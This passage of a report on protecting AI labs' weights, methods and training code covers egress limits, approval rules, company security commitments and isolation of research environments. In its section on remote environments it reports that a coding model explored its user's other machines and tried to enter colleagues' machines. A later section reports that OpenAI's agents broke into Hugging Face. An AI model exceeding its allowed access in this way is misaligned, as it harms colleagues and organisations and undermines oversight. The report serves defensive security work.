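The speed of Ruth's home internet connection may not matter either. With her cloud key, an intruder can copy files directly from her team's storage to a server rented elsewhere, without the data passing through her laptop. Servers often have far faster connections than homes, and at 10 gigabits a second the full terabyte would take about 13 minutes. Limiting the office network would therefore achieve little, and the limit has to apply to the storage and to every server that can read it.

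The limit on outgoing data also has to be somewhere the intruder can't change it. A limit set in software on a GPU server won't stop someone who has gained administrator access to that server. At SL4, RAND wants the restriction built into the hardware, for example by using cables that can carry only so much data. It suggests that the total data leaving the protected system in a year should be no more than about 5% of the size of the weights. For the imaginary model, that would be 50 GB a year, which is less than the 10 GB cap would allow in a week.

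RAND's limits for researchers at SL3 are also strict, but its examples are inconsistent. It suggests keeping total output below 1% of the size of the weights per year, or 10 GB for a one-terabyte model. It also suggests giving each approved researcher 1 GB a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. If all 50 used their full allowance, 600 GB would leave in a year. A company that copies the second example therefore also needs a cap on total output, or an intruder could combine the allowances of several stolen accounts.

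### Noticing and stopping the copy

An egress limit only slows a theft, which doesn't help if nobody notices the intruder. The intruder who attacked LiteLLM in October was in its systems for 11 days before publishing the malicious release. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, an intruder could take 110 GB in that time, more than the 100 GB that RAND tells companies to plan for. The cap is much safer when the theft would take 100 days, as it would for a full terabyte, than when it would take ten.

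Monitoring should shorten that period. RAND recommends automatic alerts for sudden rises in traffic, unusually long connections and large outputs that aren't readable text, as well as regular human checks. A company can also leave a fake copy of the weights on a poorly protected server and watch for anyone who opens it. Many experts think such traps don't work, but a fake file takes little effort to set up.

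The faster the connection, the faster defenders have to respond. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a rule under which OpenAI halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. The rule is for supervising AI models, not catching human intruders, but it is a useful example of a response time. In 30 minutes, an intruder could copy 22.5 GB at 100 megabits a second, or the whole terabyte twice at 10 gigabits a second. A half-hour response is therefore adequate only if something else has already slowed the transfer.

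Requiring two people to approve a copy of the weights can prevent the copying from starting. At SL3, RAND wants several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, to approve every full copy. An intruder who controls one researcher's workstation can request a copy but can't approve it.

Such rules fail if an intruder can switch them off or approve a request with a second stolen login, as the October attack on LiteLLM showed. RAND anticipated both problems. It insists that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, and at SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect, so an intruder who controls two employees' machines can't propose, approve and apply a change while everyone is asleep.

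Output limits were among the most disputed measures in RAND's interviews. Some experts thought they would be extremely useful and hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very disruptive. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind. A cap of 10 GB a day leaves plenty of room for scores and charts from a research cluster, but a public chatbot would reach it by sending each of a million people 10 kilobytes of text a day, or roughly 1,700 words. A bigger service would need a higher cap, which would do less to slow a thief who hid the weights among the replies.

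A company can therefore make the fourth premise false for a very large model, but it has to combine a tight limit with people who respond quickly, because neither is much use alone.

### What the companies have promised

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, a set of safeguards it first switched on in May 2025. It said at the time that these included a two-person rule for access to weights and early limits on outbound bandwidth from the systems that hold them. These safeguards are directly relevant to the third and fourth premises.

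To prevent opportunistic theft of model weights, Anthropic suggests that companies centrally control the outside applications and software updates they use. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee protection against attackers who keep adapting.

RAND's SL4 appears only in Anthropic's recommendations for the industry. Anthropic thinks roughly that level of security would be needed for models that could automate AI research or replace the few experts who can develop new chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate AI research, it also wants protection against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. But it says it can't commit to these recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that paused to meet them might fall behind careless ones.

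An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* was firmer on this point. It let Anthropic deploy, or even store, a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. The case for the change is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Someone who steals Anthropic's weights has them regardless of how Anthropic's competitors behave, but would gain little from the theft if they could easily take an equally capable model from a less secure company.

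OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person among its protections for unreleased weights. These controls are sensible, but their strength depends on details such as whether an administrator can switch off the approval rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet that threshold for cybersecurity.

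Google DeepMind has also used RAND's levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended stronger security as models gained more dangerous capabilities.

Outsiders have published much less than the companies have promised. OpenAI says independent assessments confirm that its controls work, and it cites SOC 2 Type II evaluations of its security programme. In these evaluations, an auditor checks whether a company's controls operated as described over a period, usually several months. This is decent evidence that staff follow the rules, but the auditor doesn't try to steal anything. Anthropic aims to have independent experts review its Risk Reports, which it publishes with sensitive details removed.

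RAND describes a more demanding test for SL3, in which a well-funded outside team receives an employee's login and the system's code, then tries to get at the weights. The team starts in nearly the same position as an intruder on a researcher's workstation. None of the three companies appears to have published the results of such a test. The nearest public equivalent is the outside researchers' takeover of an OpenAI employee's account in June 2026, but no public information shows whether that account could also have led to weights.

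### Stealing methods and altering training code

An intruder can steal valuable things other than weights, and can do serious damage without stealing anything. The table shows which of the four premises each goal depends on.

| Goal | Outside code runs on the workstation | The workstation has access to other systems | The intruder can read the weights | The intruder can copy them out in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
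| Steal weights | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Steal methods | Needed | Helpful, but some methods are on the workstation | Not needed | Not needed; the files are small and leave quickly |
| Alter training code | Needed | Needed, with permission to make changes | Not needed | Not needed |

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's framework to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. With input from 20 experts, they listed 44 attack vectors. Six are new, including reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder and getting information from former employees. The five security levels for insights correspond to the same five kinds of attacker as the levels for weights. A company needs suitable protection for its weights before it adds the measures for insights.

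The two studies make nearly opposite assumptions about workstations. The aim for weights is to keep them off laptops altogether, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this is extremely difficult for insights and may be impossible, because researchers keep code on their own drives. An intruder on the right laptop may therefore have the method without logging in to anything else. Copying the 5 GB of source code in the transfer example would finish before most security teams had read the first alert.

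Anyone with enough computing power to run a model can use its stolen weights at once. A stolen training technique is useful only to someone who also has the data, engineers and GPUs to apply it, or who can sell it to someone who does. But whoever applies it can reuse it for every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. On that trend, a competitor that gained a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the computing power. Most thefts would yield much less, since one laptop rarely holds everything a company has learned in a year.

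The experts in the 2026 study rated attacks through exposed credentials and compromised software packages as feasible even for the weakest attackers. But they were most concerned about people, including employees who accidentally reveal information at a conference or a party. Securing every workstation would make it harder to steal a complete, working implementation, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but it would not keep a company's methods secret.

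Several of the study's recommendations apply to habits like Ruth's. At the third level, developers should fix the exact versions of the packages they use and have someone review each one. They should copy strangers' repositories only into an environment separate from the files and devices that hold valuable methods. At the fourth level, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would also ban AI coding assistants that run on anyone else's servers.

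Egress limits, however strict, don't stop an intruder from altering training code, because nothing has to leave the company. An intruder who can change a script or a dataset can make the next model worse, or train it to misbehave in particular circumstances, using the company's own cluster. In ByteDance's case, the accused intern reportedly needed only the ability to change files that colleagues' jobs would load.

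Both RAND studies focus on theft and discuss tampering only briefly. The 2024 study recommends keeping a trusted, read-only copy of the software that protects the weights and often comparing the running version with it. RAND notes that companies could extend this method to other parts of the system. The method should work well for software that seldom changes, but it is much less suited to research code, which researchers may rewrite several times a day, because most differences from yesterday's version will be legitimate.

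Anthropic wants to collect logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that doesn't match the principles it has published for its models. This might catch a change that no single reviewer would recognise as part of a pattern. But if an intruder makes the change from a researcher's own workstation, the log will show that researcher's name and a plausible change to a file they edit every day. The intruder must then wait for someone to run the altered code, and a colleague reviewing the change could ask the researcher about it before that happens.

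## Keeping research work apart from valuable systems, and what it costs

A company can't keep every intruder off its researchers' workstations, but it can limit what each one can access. Separation means arranging work so that an intruder who compromises one system doesn't gain access to another.

Separation limits what malicious code can reach, whereas prevention stops it from running and detection finds it once it has run. Suppose Ruth tries to install litellm on the morning of a malicious release. A cooldown would prevent the compromise by blocking the new version. A monitoring program might detect the malware when it started reading her key files. If she had installed the package on a machine with a public model and no keys, the malware could run unnoticed for a week and the thief would get nothing of value. Separation works even against an attack that nobody foresaw or recognised, but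 it doesn't protect anything kept in the same place as the malware.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) divides its design principles in a similar way. The law firm Wiggin's summary, *National Cyber Security Centre publishes guidance on design principles for secure systems*, lists four aims: making compromise difficult, making disruption difficult, making detection easier and reducing the impact of a compromise. Keeping research work apart from valuable systems mainly serves the last aim.

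Two systems are separate only if nothing on one of them gives access to the other. A saved login or a folder that both can write to is enough to connect them, even if the machines are in different cities.

### Three ways to arrange Ruth's day

Ruth now uses one laptop for everything. In a remote arrangement, the laptop would only display an environment on a company server, where all her code would run. In a tiered arrangement, she would have one environment for outside code and another for ordinary research, each with its own login, and the company would keep its most valuable weights in a third. Files would have to pass a check before moving from one environment to another.

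| Step in Ruth's day | Remote arrangement | Tiered arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Install a package | It runs on the server and can use any keys there | She tries it among the outside code; ordinary research gets it after the cooldown |
| Run a paper's code and notebook | They run on the server, next to her other projects | They run among the outside code, with public data |
| Download a speech model | Her Hugging Face token is on the server | She uses a token that reads only public models, then passes on the weights as safetensors |
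| Log in to a GPU server | The SSH key moves from the laptop to the server | She can log in only from ordinary research |
| Submit a training job | No change | The job has its own identity, limited to one dataset and one results folder |
| Copy results to cloud storage | Her Amazon key is on the server | The job saves the results itself, so she needs no key |

Ruth would rarely enter the environment for weights. She would send it a request, such as to run an evaluation, and get scores back. She should also clone strangers' repositories in the outside-code environment, even if she only wants to read them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a flaw in the version-control software could let a repository run code while she clones it.

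Under the remote arrangement, a malicious package no longer runs on the computer that stores Ruth's browser passwords. Administrators can also apply the same settings to every environment and rebuild any that looks suspicious. But if they copy all her keys to the server, a malicious package can steal them there instead.

An intruder can also still get in through the laptop. The NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns*, published in 2019, calls it "browse-up" when someone administers a system from a device that is less trustworthy than the system. Many companies make people connect through a jump box, an intermediate server that records what they do. The NCSC points out that this can't make an untrustworthy laptop trustworthy, because malware on the laptop can take over the session after the user passes the second-factor check. The guidance is about administrators, but malware could take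 over Ruth's session in the same way.

The NCSC recommends the reverse, "browse-down". The engineer works on a clean device and opens email, websites and anything else risky on a virtual or remote machine, so that an infection there has no route back to the device. The UK Government's *Privileged User Access* (2026), a security standard revised in May, still covers browse-down. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends jump boxes together with dedicated, locked-down workstations.

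Few developers have such a workstation. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* puts general developers in its first managed profile, which lets them run any application and visit any website as long as the device has security software. That is reasonable for ordinary research, but a laptop with this profile shouldn't be able to access the environment that holds the weights.

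### Four awkward cases

Suppose a speech model comes out at noon and needs a library version published that morning. On her own laptop, Ruth would lift the cooldown for that package and run it on the same machine as her keys. A remote server with the same keys would be no safer. In the tiered arrangement, she could install the library at once in the tier for outside code and try the model on public recordings. She would have to wait, or get someone to review the library, before using it on the company's recordings.

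This works only if the outside-code environment can fetch packages freely. Iveson and Deary (2019), in *Navigating the landscape of non-health administrative data in Scotland*, describe analysing linked population records without such an environment, in a monitored room in Edinburgh called a "safe setting", in 2017 and 2018. They needed seven forms to get their statistics packages installed, two more for the packages those depended on, and another for a compatible version of the editing program. The room protected personal records and the work was not machine learning, but an engineer who tries several repositories a week would need far more forms under the same rules.

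Sharing a checkpoint with an outside collaborator is harder, because a valuable file has to leave the company. Ruth can upload one from her laptop in minutes, and an intruder with access to the laptop could do the same. Working on a remote server does little to prevent this unless the company restricts uploads from it. In a tiered arrangement, a second person would check the file and its recipient, then release only that file. Anything the collaborator sent back would be kept in the same tier as outside code.

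Someone has to be available to do the checking. *FAIR by design (TRACE)* describes a research platform with Jupyter notebooks where the data's owner still reviews results by hand before anyone can take them out. In Edinburgh, the time allowed for checking final results rose from 15 to 20 working days during Iveson and Deary's project. If a company took four weeks to release a checkpoint, people would soon send checkpoints some other way.

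A visiting student usually brings a laptop that the university doesn't manage. Lending the student a colleague's login is quick, but it connects that laptop to all of the colleague's work. It would be better to follow the NCSC's advice on outside suppliers and give each visitor separate access, limited to the systems they need, and record what they do. A remote environment would keep the dataset off the student's laptop, though malware on the laptop could still act through an open session. If access were tiered, the student would have no login for the weights that a thief could steal.

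A remote environment can also end up with more access than the laptop it replaced. Administrators may be tempted to build one standard environment with credentials for everything anyone on the team might need, but an intruder in any copy of it would then have the whole team's access. A coding model used inside OpenAI explored other machines belonging to the person it was working for. It also tried to enter colleagues' machines, but the boundary between accounts stopped it. That boundary can't protect one person's projects from each other, so each environment needs its own narrow, preferably short-lived, credentials.

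### The argument for strict isolation

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed design for a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models. The draft is for the highest of RAND's security levels, so its protections are meant to hold even if others fail.

The whole research network would have no connection to outside networks. Inside it, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", which run only tested and cryptographically signed code and have a physical limit on outgoing data. AI models would run their experiments elsewhere in the research network, in confined environments. Data from outside would first go to a staging area for automatic checks and human review, although, according to the draft, the best current checks are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

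The strongest part of the argument is that secure buildings and suitable chips take years to plan, so a lab that waits until it needs them will be too late. The draft's goal is for labs to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Preserving the speed of research is another stated goal. Senior security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though the draft states that contributors don't necessarily endorse it.

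Most of the burden would fall on people who work directly with weights, because training, fine-tuning and interpretability research would all happen inside the enclaves. An interpretability researcher who now rewrites her analysis ten times a day could keep doing so only if testing and signing each version took minutes.

### The argument that friction backfires

Researchers who dislike strict rules can point to how much outside software they use. *Implications of the AI security gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says a list of all the software a frontier lab's researchers use would probably be longer than the essay itself. If every item needed approval, many experiments would never happen.

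Inconvenient controls can also make security worse. A researcher who can't plot a chart inside the protected environment may copy the checkpoint to an unprotected laptop. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* advises companies to install every tool that administrators need on their locked-down machines, so that they aren't tempted to work on others. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on lab researchers' own hardware. This suggests that local copies are convenient, though the talk doesn't show that strict rules led researchers to make them.

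Some security tools go unused partly because they are awkward. *Playing in the Sandbox* (2025) studied developers using Seccomp, a Linux tool that restricts what a program may ask the operating system to do. Seccomp can confuse even people who have used it before, and the paper gives this as one reason few developers sandbox their programs. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) tested four kinds of protection for coding agents. The content filter clashed so badly with the other controls that the researchers switched it off except when testing the filter itself. Restricting the agent through the operating system worked well enough to keep, and the researchers built it into a package that installs with a single command.

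These examples are a good reason not to make each engineer build their own barriers, but a weaker reason to give up on separation. Ruth is much more likely to use a separate environment for outside code if it opens with one click and already has PyTorch and a GPU.

Separation may even save time. In a LessWrong discussion, *Adopting new hardware will require modifying security-critical code*, one participant argues that isolating workers from each other generally makes them less efficient. Another replies that it often makes them more efficient, because one person's mistake no longer disrupts everyone else's work. Both could be right about different systems. Giving each project its own Python environment prevents breakages, but GPUs reserved for one person sit idle when that person isn't using them.

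### Why universities can't copy the labs

Academics also object that nobody is paid to run any of this. *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software* (2025) finds that even most good-quality research software has inadequate protection against supply-chain attacks. The people who write it are usually researchers with papers to finish. Most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed also had no budget for cloud computing.

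A separate environment without enough staff can be worse than an ordinary one. Staff shortages or training delayed Iveson and Deary's visits three times. When their dataset turned out to lack a variable, staff extracted a corrected version two days later, but because of a staff shortage it took almost six more weeks to reach the researchers.

Universities also gain less from the most expensive measures. A group that plans to publish its weights has little reason to build an enclave for them, but it still needs to protect its members' logins, any confidential data, and the checkpoints its results depend on.

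### What is known about the cost

The best evidence from a lab is OpenAI's description of the changes it made after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI reported that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also removed vulnerable shared services and cut permanent access rights. Its new network controls are meant to stop a single compromised job from reaching the internet or other internal networks on its own.

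OpenAI didn't quantify the delays. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers, but that is overhead for detection, not separation. Much of the disruption came from rebuilding systems that were already in use, so a lab that kept research separate from the start might lose less time. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access for frontier training before it resumed training its most advanced models and using them internally.

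OpenAI had already tried dividing up information among its staff. SiliconANGLE (2025), summarising a Financial Times article, reports that this slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together. One anonymous source said that "you either had everything or nothing", but added that people were gradually getting access to what they needed. This is only one person's account, but it is consistent with the first version of the system being too crude.

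Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the first two of their five levels to impose little burden, the third to be noticeable, and the top two to change how an organisation works. The top level could include travel bans and living quarters on site. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were expensive and necessary against capable attackers, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so these judgements came mainly from people who would not have to work under the rules.

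Nobody seems to have published a survey that measures how many hours machine-learning engineers lose to separation or how often they get around it. If separation took even ten minutes out of every eight-hour day, a lab with 1,000 researchers would lose the work of about 21 of them. A lab could easily measure this by timing how long people wait for packages and file releases, and counting the requests they abandon.

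### When a control hasn't reached everyone

In May, the TanStack malware infected two OpenAI devices, neither of which had yet received the company's new package settings. The settings were meant to prevent infection, but they could not protect those two devices, however well they worked on the rest.

Partial coverage helps less than it seems to. Suppose 95% of a company's developers have a cooldown, and 20 developers chosen at random try to install a malicious release. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them is unprotected.

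Once the malware was running, the damage depended on what the two employees could access. Their access included signing certificates, so OpenAI had to re-sign its apps for Windows, Mac, iOS and Android, and it temporarily restricted how staff could release code. If a separate service had held the signing keys and returned only signed apps, the same infection would probably have caused much less work.

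Companies often have security measures that are only partly rolled out. Williams and Migues (2025), in *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption by Software*, interviewed 61 people at nine companies that were working hard on software supply chain security. These companies were still in the early stages of adopting measures against malicious components and attacks on build systems. On the study's scale, a measure that two teams had fully adopted and others were starting to use scored 0.75 out of 1, but it would give no protection against an intruder who reached a team still waiting for it.

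A company can reduce this risk by first protecting the people who have the most valuable access. It can also pause work that isn't protected yet. OpenAI's unprotected devices stayed in use in May, but in August many training and evaluation jobs for its Astra model remained paused until they met the new requirements. Pausing work avoids that exposure but is much more disruptive, so it makes sense mainly for the most dangerous or valuable systems.

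### Which measures to take first

An intruder could reach Ruth through malicious packages, research code and notebooks, model files, coding agents, stolen logins and keys, or another account on a shared machine. The table ranks measures by how many of these six routes they close or narrow. The counts are a judgement, and when two measures tie, the one that suits the team better ranks higher.

| Measure | Ways in it closes or narrows | Student | University group | Frontier lab |
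|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep weights where only reviewed code can run | All six, but only as routes to the weights | Not needed | Rarely worthwhile | 1 |
| Run outside code and agents away from valuable keys and data | Packages, research code, model files, agents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Use lock files and a cooldown on every machine | Packages, including those that research code or an agent installs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
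| Replace long-lived keys with short-lived, narrow ones | Stolen keys, and movement between shared machines | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Give everyone a separate account and private folders | Other accounts, and swapped checkpoints | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Use safetensors and weights-only loading | Model files | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The ranking doesn't account for effort or how common each attack is. A student with ten minutes should set the cooldown first, since malicious packages are far better documented than malicious model files, and then set up a container for running strangers' code. If the student's university doesn't offer short-lived keys, deleting unused keys and putting a passphrase on the SSH key is a fair substitute.

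One person in a university group can build a standard container for outside code and a read-only Python environment for everything else, so the others don't have to build their own. The group can also set an end date for each visitor's account when creating it.

A frontier lab needs every measure in the table, because an enclave for weights leaves its methods and training code exposed. Such a lab also has the staff to make the safe environment faster than a laptop, with more GPUs and packages that already work together. Researchers then have a reason to use it even when nobody is checking.
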